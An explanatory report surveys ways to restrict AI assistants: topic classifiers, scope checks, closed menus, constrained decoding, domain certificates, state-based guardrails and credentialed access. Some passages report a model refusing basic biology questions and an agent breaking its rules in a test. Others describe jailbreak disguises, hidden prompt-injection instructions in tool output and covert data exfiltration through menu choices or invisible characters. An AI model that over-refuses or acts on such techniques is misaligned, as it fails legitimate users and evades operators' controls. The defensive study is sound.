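When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, in June 2026, it used classifiers to restrict the model by subject. According to Toohey (2026), in *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers). The restriction on biology was by far the broadest. In tests by The Verge, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), Fable 5 would not describe a cell membrane or explain what causes hay fever, though it sometimes answered "What is DNA?". The fallback model, Opus 4.8, could answer nearly all the questions that Fable 5 declined. In chemistry, however, Fable 5 briefly described the explosive TNT and withheld only how to make it.

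Anthropic says it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the model, because harmful and beneficial work in biology can look the same. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Capable attackers also know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

This was a broad content filter rather than a scope restriction, because it allowed any request that no rule mentioned. Fable 5 would write a poem, plan a holiday or explain a tax form even though nobody had listed those tasks as allowed. It would also have helped with a dangerous subject that Anthropic had not thought of.

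The launch classifier did share one feature with a scope restriction: it mostly had to detect whether a request was about biology, not whether it was harmful. It came close to denying biology requests by default. The classifier that replaced it in August has to separate everyday health and education questions from research that could be misused, which is much closer to assessing harm.

The broad block let Anthropic release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a better classifier. It probably also made harmful requests harder to disguise. An attacker who passes off weapons work as vaccine research gains nothing if the filter blocks vaccine research too, and it is difficult to remove every sign of biology from a question and still get a useful answer. This advantage is unmeasured, as Anthropic's announcement gives no attack success rate for either version.

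The restrictions affected students, patients and biologists. In Anthropic's tests, the August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, so the company was probably willing to allow most of the requests that the launch version diverted, given more precise rules. Professional researchers were affected most and gained little from the update, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic planned separate access for verified professionals.

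### Is topic easier to judge than harm?

Delcourt and colleagues point out that there is no universal agreement on which uses of a model are unacceptable. They recommend that each organization limit its assistant to its own purpose, as security engineers do when they deny all access that nobody has approved. The hope that such limits will also resist jailbreaks rests on three premises:

1. It is easier to judge whether a request belongs to a job than whether it is harmful.
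2. A judgment that is easy on ordinary requests is also hard for an attacker to mislead.
3. Most harmful requests lie outside the job.

**Ease of judgment.** A reader can usually tell from a question alone whether it concerns flights, but whether it is harmful may depend on who is asking, what they intend and what they could find elsewhere. In Uber's test, however, a classifier given only a general description of the assistant caught 92.6% of attacks and 57.3% of off-topic messages. A good list of what was allowed nearly closed the gap. The results show that fluent, reasonable requests can be hard to recognize as outside an assistant's job, though not that subtle harm is easy to recognize, because most of the attacks were blatant.

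People find some boundaries hard to judge too. Lei and colleagues removed doubtful cases by keeping only the on-topic questions that all three of their human annotators accepted. Five human reviewers judged whether an agent had broken its rules in 100 runs that Caldwell and colleagues used to check their judge model, and all five agreed on only 68 of the runs. The premise is therefore most plausible for a narrow job with a clear boundary and a nearly complete list of functions.

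**Resistance to deception.** Qwen-3 refused 99.3% of plain off-topic questions but only 28.7% of disguised ones. The second premise is therefore false as a general rule, because a model can judge plain cases accurately and still be easily misled.

A scope check has an advantage when it reads the reply. If a bank's assistant starts to explain a chemical synthesis, the check can stop it without deciding whether the synthesis is dangerous. An attacker could ask for the answer in banking terms, much as testers had Anthropic's model call reagents "food flavorings", but would then have to disguise the answer as well as the question. None of these studies ran the same adaptive attacker against a scope check and a harm filter, so the size of this advantage remains unclear.

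**Harm within the permitted topic.** Suppose that a share h of the harmful requests an assistant receives falls within its job, and that the scope check wrongly accepts a share m of the others. If it accepts everything within the job, the share of harmful requests that get past the check is

h + (1 − h) × m.

To take invented values, h might be 5% for the airline and 80% for a coding assistant, since malware is code. If the airline's check misses 1% of off-topic requests, about 6% of harmful requests get through, and about five in six of those are about bookings. If attackers disguise their requests and the check misses 37% of them, as GPT-5 did in Lei and colleagues' test, about 40% of harmful requests get through. For the coding assistant, a check that misses 1% of off-topic requests still lets through about 80% of harmful ones. The model's own refusals or a content filter may stop some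 of the requests that the check accepts.

The third premise therefore depends on the assistant's job, and so does the benefit of restricting its scope. Restricting an assistant to a narrow job excludes most kinds of harm without having to recognize each one, but a biology assistant would have to accept the subject in which its most dangerous requests arise. Narrowing the job further does not always help, because an assistant can do something it shouldn't while staying within scope. The helpdesk agent in Caldwell and colleagues' test was still working on helpdesk tickets when it broke its rule, and a passenger who asks the airline's assistant for someone else's itinerary is asking about a booking.

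## Restricting scope by construction: closed menus, grammars and certified domains

A clever prompt can mislead any scope check that relies on learned judgment. A developer can avoid this by making certain outputs impossible, whatever a user gets the model to attempt. The airline could have its assistant choose among prewritten replies, force its output into a fixed format, or leave out the refund tool. A newer method allows free text but puts a proven upper limit on the probability of each forbidden answer.

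### Closed menus

For a closed menu, the developer writes a fixed list of replies or actions. The model returns the number of one item, and ordinary software sends that reply or carries out that action. If the model returns anything else, the software discards it and sends a default reply. A jailbreak can make the model pick the wrong item, but it can't add an item to the list.

A choice among n items conveys at most log₂ n bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A menu of 64 replies therefore conveys at most

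log₂ 64 = 6 bits per turn.

By comparison, the free-text note on the airline's form could hold 200 characters from an alphabet of 30, so a full-length note can convey 200 × log₂ 30, or about 981 bits. An attacker who got the model to use its menu choices as a code would need 164 turns to extract one such note, and the airline could end the session long before that. Even a long menu conveys very little per turn, since doubling it to 128 replies adds only one bit.

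Prewritten replies can also contain blanks for details such as a flight's number and departure time. If software fills the blanks from the airline's database, they don't let the model convey any more information. If the model itself picks one of 300 flight numbers, it can convey another 8.2 bits, more than the choice of reply conveys.

A small number of bits can still do harm. One bit is enough to reveal whether a particular person is on a flight, and one choice can send a refund to the wrong person. The developer therefore has to make sure that every item is acceptable even when an attacker chooses it. A person can check 64 items before launch, whereas nobody could read all the possible notes. (A menu whose items change during the session is a form of per-state governance.)

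### Selecting actions and withholding tools

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) applies the closed menu to agents. In its "action-selector" pattern, the model translates a request into one or more predefined actions, and their results never return to the model. A shop's chatbot might have three actions: fetching a link to the customer's last order, pointing the customer to the password settings, and pointing the customer to the payment settings. Some actions can be templates, such as a fixed database query with blanks for the model to fill in.

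This design makes the agent immune to instructions hidden in files, orders or web pages, because the model never reads them. The model does read the user's message, but the user can only influence which listed action it chooses.

A menu also handles mixed requests better than a topic classifier. If a customer combines a question about sofas with an unrelated one, a classifier that makes one decision about the whole message may let both through. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest comparing the message with a list of approved requests and scoring how similar they are in meaning. An attacker may be able to manipulate the score, but if the software then runs the matching approved request instead of the customer's own words, the attacker only gets something already on the list.

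The surest way to keep an assistant from issuing refunds is not to give it a refund tool. The application can't carry out a call it has no code for, although, as with a locked tool, another path to the payment system would defeat the restriction. Removing the tool also doesn't stop the assistant from falsely telling a passenger that it has issued a refund.

General-purpose agents need more tools, but may not need all of them for every task. In the "plan-then-execute" pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted material. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step, but it can change what the email says.

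Even a short list of tools can allow harmful actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to two ordinary commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. A hidden instruction could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

A safer design gives each untrusted document to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a limited answer. For example, when a system collects a month's invoices, a separate model checks each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is wrongly included, and an attacker could already get a file included by submitting a real invoice.

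### Constrained decoding

A closed menu is too rigid when the output has several parts, such as an action, a flight number and a date. A developer can instead describe the permitted format and block every token that would break it. This technique is known as constrained decoding, and it works as follows:

1. The developer writes a grammar, or a schema that lists the fields and the values each may take.
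2. Software compiles this description into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks how far the output has progressed and what may come next.
3. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
4. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero.
5. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token at random according to the result.
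6. The automaton moves to its next position, and the process repeats until the output is complete.

If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and m(v) is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the new probability is

p′(v) = m(v) p(v) / Σ m(u) p(u),

where the sum runs over all tokens u. In practice, as *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) describes, the software usually sets the raw scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity before converting scores to probabilities, which has the same effect.

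Suppose the airline permits only three outputs, "refund", "rebook" and "status", and the model has a vocabulary of five tokens. A jailbreak has made the model very likely to start its output with "Sure". The probabilities are invented.

| Token | First step: model | First step: after masking | After "re": model | After "re": after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| re | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0 |
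| status | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| fund | 0.01 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| book | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

At the first step, the permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.08, so the probability of "re" rises from 0.06 to 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. The model can't write "Sure", even though that token's probability was 0.9, and it still couldn't if the probability were 0.9999.

As a side effect, masking one token at a time can change which permitted output is most likely. In the example, the model without masking would have written "status" with a probability of 2% and "refund" with a probability of 0.06 × 0.30 = 1.8%. With masking, the probabilities are 25% and 56%. The order changes because the first step does not account for how much probability the later steps will remove.

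Early implementations checked the whole vocabulary at every step, which was slow. Willard and Louf (2023) showed in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* how to compute in advance which tokens are valid at each position of the automaton, so the software only has to look them up. A simple automaton can't track arbitrarily deep nesting, such as brackets within brackets, so for nested formats the software adds a stack that records which brackets are still open.

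The major developers now offer constrained decoding as a standard feature. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that training alone got a version of GPT-4o to match complicated schemas 93% of the time on the company's benchmark, and that constrained decoding raised this to 100%. Anthropic followed in November 2025, according to *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). In its current documentation, *Structured outputs*, the company promises valid tool names and inputs as well as valid replies. A developer can also use a schema to create a closed menu by listing the only values a field may take. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* says developers need not worry about the model inventing a value outside such a list.

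The guarantee has two exceptions in OpenAI's system. The model may refuse an unsafe request, and the system then reports a refusal instead of returning the form. The output may also reach a length limit and stop early, leaving the form incomplete. The airline's software should therefore check that a form is complete before acting on it.

Amer and colleagues show that software can enforce some rules exactly, including rules about form. Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of the output, so the text inside a permitted field can still be false, rude or unsafe.

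### Valid forms with wrong or harmful contents

A model's output can match the required format and still contain the wrong order. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested four open models on 300 restaurant orders, each with one correct result. The menu had seven items, and some orders conflicted with an allergy or diet or asked for something unavailable. The table shows the results with constrained output. An "unsafe acceptance" means the model accepted an order it should have rejected or queried.

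| Model | Valid form | Entirely correct | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

In tests with no attacker, Gemma accepted an order for satay noodles from a customer with a peanut allergy. Qwen3 put avocado in both of a customer's vegan bowls when the customer wanted it in only one.

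The correctness measure is strict, since one wrong detail fails the whole order. The models are also small or fairly old, and Li warns against treating the rates as estimates for a real restaurant. The main result is still convincing because all four models produced valid forms every time, while their error rates differed greatly.

A better schema would have prevented some of the mistakes. Qwen3 accepted a burger with pineapple, a topping the restaurant did not offer, so the schema evidently did not limit toppings to the menu. But a fixed list cannot determine whether noodles on the menu are safe for a particular customer. Li recommends checking each order against the catalog and the safety rules in separate software, and asking the customer when the check fails instead of guessing at a correction.

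Free-text fields are the other main weakness, since the note on the airline's form can still contain an insult or another passenger's address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could use an email draft to smuggle out private data in invisible characters. A grammar can exclude these characters, but not every way of expressing the same data in ordinary words.

Format constraints can also weaken a model's own refusals. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Choices Become Risks* when they gave 14 models tasks with no option to refuse. Adding such an option helped several models.

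Masking can cause other problems too. An OpenAI employee quoted in Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* said that failures become rarer but more serious, because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) describes a subtler problem, in which a model forced to write "racecar" might build it from the tokens "r", "a", "ce" and "car" instead of the usual ones. The text looks the same, but the model continues from the tokens, so an unusual split can affect what it writes next.

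### Domain certification

A medical assistant has to write free text because a menu can't cover every question, and a grammar can't keep that text on the subject of medicine. For such assistants, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) propose a guarantee in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*. The system can still produce forbidden text, but the guarantee limits the probability of this for every possible prompt.

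Let M(y | x) be the probability that the whole system gives the answer y to the prompt x, and let F be the set of forbidden answers. The system has a domain certificate at level ε if

M(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every answer y in F.

The condition covers every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. A system can also have a separate limit for each answer, which Emde and colleagues call an atomic certificate.

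Their method, VALID, combines a capable general model L with a small guide model G. The developer trains G only on text from the permitted domain, such as medical questions and answers. G never sees the user's prompt, so the user can't jailbreak it directly. For each request:

1. L writes a candidate answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The software calculates L(y | x), the probability that L would give this answer to this prompt, and G(y), the probability that G would write the same text without the prompt.
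3. It accepts the answer if log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, where k is a threshold that the developer sets.
4. Otherwise it discards the answer and L tries again, up to T times in total. If every attempt fails, the system declines to answer.

The bound is

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The software accepts y only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the probability of producing and accepting y in any one attempt can't exceed that amount. Over T attempts, the probability is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt x, so no choice of prompt can raise it.

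For an answer of ten tokens, with k = 5 and T = 1, the bound is 2⁵⁰ × G(y). If the answer is about medicine, G might give each token an average probability of 2⁻⁴, so that G(y) = 2⁻⁴⁰. The bound is then 2¹⁰, which is more than 1 and so places no limit on the answer. If the answer is about tax fraud, G might give each token an average probability of 2⁻¹⁰, so that G(y) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The bound is then 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵.

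A successful jailbreak normally makes the forbidden answer very likely under L. With this rule, that raises the ratio of L to G, so the software rejects the answer. The attacker has to find a prompt that makes the answer unlikely enough under L to pass, but then L will rarely write it.

### The cost of a certificate

In the main test, L was Llama 3 8B and G was a much smaller model that the researchers trained from scratch on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. The forbidden set was answers to general questions on other subjects, such as geography. Without a certificate, the system scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. With ε = 10⁻⁵ the score fell to 66.7%, and with the stricter ε = 10⁻¹⁰ it fell to 47.7%, about a third fewer correct answers than without a certificate.

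These scores are indirect. The researchers counted a question as correct if L chose the right short answer and the software also accepted a full-length reference answer. They did not judge full-length answers that the system wrote for the benchmark.

Allowing more attempts can recover some of the lost answers. If each attempt at a legitimate request has a 20% chance of rejection, three attempts cut the chance of no answer to 0.2³, or 0.8%. However, the bound triples and the system does more computation. Extra attempts do not help if the software rejects every good answer to a question.

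The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden answer, but not their combined probability. If there are a billion ways to word the same tax advice, and each has a probability of up to 10⁻¹⁰, the combined probability could be as high as 10%. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the combined probability, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe the forbidden set precisely.

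They suggest ε ≈ 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate about one answer from a forbidden test set per year. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year, so each forbidden answer would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average. But for a test set of 1,000 forbidden answers, these limits add up to about 300 appearances a year. The true number would probably be much lower, because the calculation assumes the worst case for every answer, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that.

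The researchers also could not check every member of F, so they set the domain certificate using a finite sample of forbidden answers. The formula still gives a valid bound for any answer outside the sample, but that bound may be larger than ε. Short answers are especially hard to restrict because G has fewer tokens over which to lower their probability.

A certificate also doesn't ensure that the permitted answers are good. G doesn't take the prompt as input, so a tax assistant might answer "Once a year" when asked how often to shower, because that is a sensible answer to a question about tax returns. A small guide model may also fail to distinguish a correct medical statement from its opposite. The method can keep an assistant from giving a long explanation of tax fraud, but it offers little protection against dangerous medical advice.

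VALID's guarantee is still unusual because it holds for every prompt. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies a limit on the rate at which a judge model misses attacks, but only for exchanges drawn from the same distribution as the calibration examples. A change in the mix of attacks can invalidate that limit, and it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. VALID's bound holds in both cases, although it applies to individual answers rather than the overall miss rate.

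### The price in usefulness

Forcing a model into a format can have very little effect on accuracy. In Li's test, GPT-OSS got 83.0% of orders entirely right when the prompt only described the schema and 81.3% when the software enforced it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Narrowing the task may even help. *Less Is More* (2026) argues that models are better at filling in a fixed form than at writing queries in a specialized programming language, so letting ordinary code build the query from the form can be more reliable.

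The larger losses come from removing choices. A menu fails when a customer makes a legitimate request the developer did not anticipate, such as booking a seat for a cello. The file assistant that can run only predefined commands is safe from hidden instructions, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say it mostly loses the ability to search by meaning, which was the reason to use a language model. A database assistant that never sees the results of its queries can't detect an incomplete answer and try again.

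These losses depend on how varied the job is. An airline can probably list nearly every action its assistant should take on a booking, and it can send the cello request to a human. But it can't list every sentence a worried passenger might need to hear, so it may make sense to restrict actions to a menu and leave the wording free, with a content filter on the text. This division doesn't work for a coding assistant, because the text it writes is itself a program that someone may run.

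## How per-state governance works

A closed menu can limit the airline's assistant to a few actions, but it offers the same actions to everyone at all times. The airline wants to issue a refund only to the right passenger, for the right amount, and after that passenger has agreed. To enforce this, a guardrail must keep a record of what has happened and check it before each action.

### A refund from start to finish

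The table lists the airline's states, permitted sets P(s) and transitions δ(s, e) in more detail than the earlier version. It adds a state for a refund that the airline has quoted but the passenger has not yet accepted.

| State | What the record holds | What the assistant may do | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified (start) | Nothing | Answer general questions; show the login page | The login service reports a success: go to "identified" |
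| Identified | The passenger's account | Also look up this passenger's bookings and request a refund quote | The fare system returns an amount: go to "refund quoted" |
| Refund quoted | Account, booking and amount | Also show the quote with a confirmation button | The passenger presses the button: go to "refund confirmed". The passenger declines: go back to "identified" |
| Refund confirmed | The same, plus the confirmation | Also issue this one refund | The software starts the refund: go back to "identified" |

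Each time the model proposes an action, the software reads the current state s from its own database and checks whether the action is in P(s). If it is, the software carries it out; otherwise, it refuses and tells the model which condition is missing. Whenever an event e occurs, the software replaces s with the next state, δ(s, e).

Suppose a passenger asks for a refund before logging in. The model proposes a refund call, the software refuses it because P(unidentified) contains no refunds, and the assistant shows the login page. After she logs in, the model looks up her booking and requests a quote. The fare system returns $150, and the software records the booking and the amount. When she presses the button, the permitted set gains exactly one refund call, for that booking and $150. The software changes the state before it sends the payment, so it would refuse a second call that arrived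 while the first was in progress.

Suppose she has jailbroken the model and can make it propose anything. If it proposes a $1,500 refund, the software will reject it in every state. Typing "I have already confirmed" changes nothing, because only the button produces the confirmation event. She can still get the model to write something rude or false. The protection also depends on a correct record.

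### Security automata

This design is older than language models. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) defines a "security automaton", which has a set of states, one or more starting states, a set of input symbols (the steps a program might take) and a transition function. It needs no separate permitted set, because a step is permitted if the automaton has a transition for it:

P(s) = {a : δ(s, a) is defined}.

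One of Schneider's examples stops a program from sending messages after it has read a file, so that it can't leak what it read. The automaton starts in a state that has a transition for every step. Reading a file moves it to another state, which has no transition for sending a message. A monitor runs alongside the program and gives the automaton each step the program is about to take. If the current state has a transition for that step, the program takes the step and the automaton follows the transition. Otherwise, the monitor ends the program.

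The program must not be able to write to the automaton's variables, or it could reset them. The monitor must also recognize every way of sending a message, and some may be obscure. The airline has the same problem if its assistant can return money by issuing a voucher or rebooking a passenger on a cheaper flight.

Ending the whole program is a drastic response to one bad step. *More Enforceable Security Policies*, a successor to Schneider's paper, describes monitors that can also suppress a single action or insert new ones. The airline's guardrail suppresses the refund call and lets the conversation continue.

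NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails brought a similar structure to chatbots in 2023 with dialogue flows, in which a developer specifies how the assistant should respond at each point in a conversation. The choice of flow depends partly on a language model, so the flows are less strict than a security automaton.

### Why the text is not enough

Suppose a command is safe in one state and dangerous in another. A judge that reads only the command receives the same input both times. If it always gives the same verdict, it is wrong in one of the two states. If it answers at random and gives the verdict that is right in the first state with probability q, it gives the verdict that is right in the second with probability 1 − q. The expected number of correct verdicts is

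q + (1 − q) = 1,

or one out of two again. A more intelligent judge does no better, because the missing information is not in the text.

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, November 2026) tested this on commands to industrial controllers, the computers that run factory machines. "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is safe when the light curtain, a beam that detects people reaching into the machine, is clear. When something interrupts the beam, the machine must stay still. "Switch the heater on" is safe when the tank is at 40°C but unsafe at 92°C.

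The test had 50 items, each a command combined with a machine state. Thirty of the items formed 15 pairs, each with the same command in a safe and an unsafe state. In 12 pairs, only one value differed. Four open models had to allow or deny each command, first from the text alone, then with the machine's safety rules added, and then with its current state added too. A model solved a pair only if it got both answers right.

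| Model | Pairs solved: text only | Text and rules | Text, rules and state | Items correct with everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 13 | 48 of 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

Without the state, the two prompts in each pair were identical, so the models solved three pairs only by luck, as their answers varied between runs. Adding the state helped three models greatly, but Llama still denied 94% of the items. An ordinary program that applied the rules to the state solved all 15 pairs. The same rules had determined the correct answers, so this result shows only that the information was sufficient.

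Ordinary accuracy can hide a model's inability to tell safe states from unsafe ones. Given only text, Mistral Small denied every command and got 33 of 50 right, while Mistral 7B allowed every command and got 17 right. Neither model could tell the states apart, and their scores differed only because 33 of the items were unsafe.

Taukoor and colleagues also ran two text-only guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3, on a separate set of 209 commands. The table leaves out ten commands that claimed someone had given approval.

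| Kind of command | Llama Guard 3 | Granite Guardian 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe because of the machine's state | Missed 28 of 28 | Missed 16 of 28 |
| Asks for a value outside the allowed range | Missed 31 of 35 | Missed 8 of 35 |
| Asks to bypass a protection | Missed 34 of 87 | Missed 2 of 87 |
| Harmless under normal conditions | Blocked 2 of 49 | Blocked 26 of 49 |

Granite flagged 12 of the 28 commands that depended on state, but it had no information about the machine, so it would have flagged the same commands when they were safe. It did much better on attempts to bypass a protection, which are visible in the wording. To catch values outside the allowed range, a model needs the rules but not the state. Mistral 7B denied 8 of 35 such commands without the rules and 32 with them.

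The researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves, and the models are small, so the scores are weak evidence of how often such errors happen in factories. But the argument about identical inputs doesn't depend on the sample, and it applies equally to the airline's refunds.

### Steps in a task: LeanGuard

The software that runs an agent's tools can easily record which steps the agent has completed. LeanGuard, the default-deny system from Sankar and colleagues, uses such a record together with the company's database. It handles each tool call as follows:

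1. The agent proposes an ordinary tool call, and LeanGuard intercepts it before the tool runs.
2. LeanGuard takes a snapshot of the database and works out the facts that the rules need, such as who owns an order.
3. It checks the rules against these facts and its log of earlier events. A rule can require that something happened in the preceding event, that it happened at least once, or that a condition has held ever since some event. It can also consider only events about the same order.
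4. If the call passes, LeanGuard logs it before running the tool. If the connection then fails and nobody knows whether a refund went out, the log entry stops the agent from sending another.
5. If the call fails, LeanGuard tells the agent which rule it broke and gives a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

A rule for a shop might require the agent to read an order's status before changing the order. A customer's confirmation covers one action with its exact details, and the agent can use it only once.

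In one example, a tool's output contains a hidden instruction to charge an exchange to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard denies the agent's call because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange. The agent then asks the customer and submits a corrected call, which passes.

The rules are written in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program allows a call only if the rules permit it under a separate logical definition of the rules' meaning. The proof doesn't show that the rules match the company's written policy. A language model drafted the rules from that policy, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

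LeanGuard was tested on two benchmarks with five open models of up to 27 billion parameters. τ²-bench has 278 customer service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, each with a simulated customer. DTap tests agents against direct attacks and against indirect attacks hidden in material they read.

| Measure | No guardrail | LeanGuard with hints |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
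| τ²-bench: runs with a forbidden action | At least 2.0% | 0% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap, telecom only: harmless tasks completed | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| DTap, telecom only: direct attacks that succeeded | 55.1% | 2.4% |

The 0% on τ²-bench follows from the design, because "forbidden" here means forbidden by the rules LeanGuard enforces. The effect on task completion is more informative. With hints, completion fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. Without hints, it fell to 68.9%, which is hard to explain by chance. The loss was concentrated in the shop, where completion fell by 7.9 percentage points even with hints.

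On DTap, the agents had permission to read records but not to change anything, so LeanGuard also blocked most of the legitimate work. The telecom results are the fairest test, because harmless telecom tasks rarely required changes. LeanGuard stopped nearly all direct attacks there without reducing task completion. It was much less effective against attacks whose harm lay entirely in the agent's reply. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded 30.2% of the time with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it.

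### Verified identity and authority

Legitimate and harmful questions about biology can look the same. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that a filter that relies on content alone therefore has to refuse some legitimate users or help some attackers.

Wybitul proposes to use credentials that someone has checked outside the conversation. A classifier assigns each output to a risk category, such as advanced virology, and ordinary software looks up whether the user has the credentials for that category. If C(w) is the set of credentials required for output w, and V is the set the user holds, then

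w passes if and only if every credential in C(w) is also in V.

Most outputs would require no credentials. A virology answer might require a credential confirmed by a recognized research institution, and the system would refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone. A user could not gain a credential by claiming to be a virologist, but a jailbreak could still fool the classifier into putting virology in a harmless category. The proposal includes no experiments.

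Anthropic already uses identity this way by reserving Mythos, the version of Fable with looser safeguards, for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 passes requests for exploit code and penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its defenses) to an Opus model.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two ways to get access to the current version of Mythos. Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which also covers some Opus and Sonnet models. Researchers in biology and medicine apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. This program loosens the biology safeguards for professional research but leaves the others in place, so a verified biologist still does not get help with cyberattacks.

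Similarly, OpenAI offers a less restricted service to selected institutions through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, after considering their biosafety and security controls, among other things.

The restricted state may reduce performance only slightly for most work. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. The restrictions hinder people who need the restricted subjects and have not been verified. Verification also establishes who someone is more reliably than what they intend. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

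### Evidence from a conversation

Many jailbreaks build up over several messages, each of which looks harmless. A guardrail can respond by keeping a running estimate of whether an attack is under way. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, November 2026) describes a system that scores the conversation after each turn, with low scores indicating a likely jailbreak. The conversation is either open or halted. If the score falls to a threshold λ or below, the system withholds the latest reply and halts the conversation, after which it permits no further replies.

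The score can depend on the whole conversation, but most of the classifiers in the experiments read only the latest turn. With those classifiers, the only state the system keeps is whether it has already halted. The state is also less trustworthy than a login record, because the system infers it from text that the attacker partly writes.

Conf-Guard's main advance is a statistical guarantee. The operator chooses a target, such as stopping 90% of malicious conversations before the user sees an unsafe reply, and sets the threshold as follows:

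1. Collect malicious conversations, say 60, and mark the turn at which each first produces an unsafe reply.
2. For each conversation, find the lowest score up to and including that turn. Any threshold at or above this value would have stopped the conversation in time.
3. Multiply the target by one more than the number of conversations, which gives 0.9 × 61 = 54.9, and round up to 55.
4. Sort the 60 lowest scores in ascending order and use the 55th as the threshold λ.

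When another malicious conversation arrives from the same source, its lowest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 61 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than λ is at least 55/61, or 90.2%. This holds for any scoring method and any distribution of scores.

The guarantee requires the new conversation to be "exchangeable" with the calibration conversations, meaning that their order carries no information. It allows for attackers who adapt within a conversation, but a technique invented after the operator set the threshold can break it. When Zhang and colleagues tested the system on kinds of attack absent from the calibration set, the guarantee still held in most cases but not all. The 90% is also an average over all malicious conversations from the source, so a particular technique could succeed much more often.

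A poor scoring method can meet the target by halting nearly every conversation, including harmless ones. The researchers therefore added a second score, which measures how far a message is from a collection of harmless ones. They compared filters at settings that halted 5% of harmless conversations. On attacks written by people, the best version of Conf-Guard let through 19.8%, compared with 31.4% for the best existing classifier. When the target model had instructions to comply with requests, the figures were 47.2% and 56.2%. Stopping 90% of those attacks would require halting far more than 5% of harmless conversations.

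### Steering away from unsafe states

Halting a conversation is usually safe, but if a language model is steering a car toward an obstacle, refusing to act will cause a crash. Some guardrails therefore replace a bad action with a better one. Sankar and colleagues tested a simple form of this on recorded runs. When LeanGuard had denied a call because of a wrong value, a program searched for a similar call that the rules would allow. It found one in 88 of 252 cases, most often a call that directed a refund to the original payment method.

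Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, use a more general method from control theory, the study of how to keep machines and other changing systems within limits. They define a margin ℓ(s) that is positive when state s is safe and negative when the system has failed. For a car, it might be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is

V(s) = max over all ways of acting of (min over all future times t of ℓ(sₜ)).

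This is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Let Q(s, a) be the same value when the system first takes action a. The guardrail lets an action through if Q(s, a) is positive and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q. In the notation for per-state governance,

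P(s) = {a : Q(s, a) > 0}.

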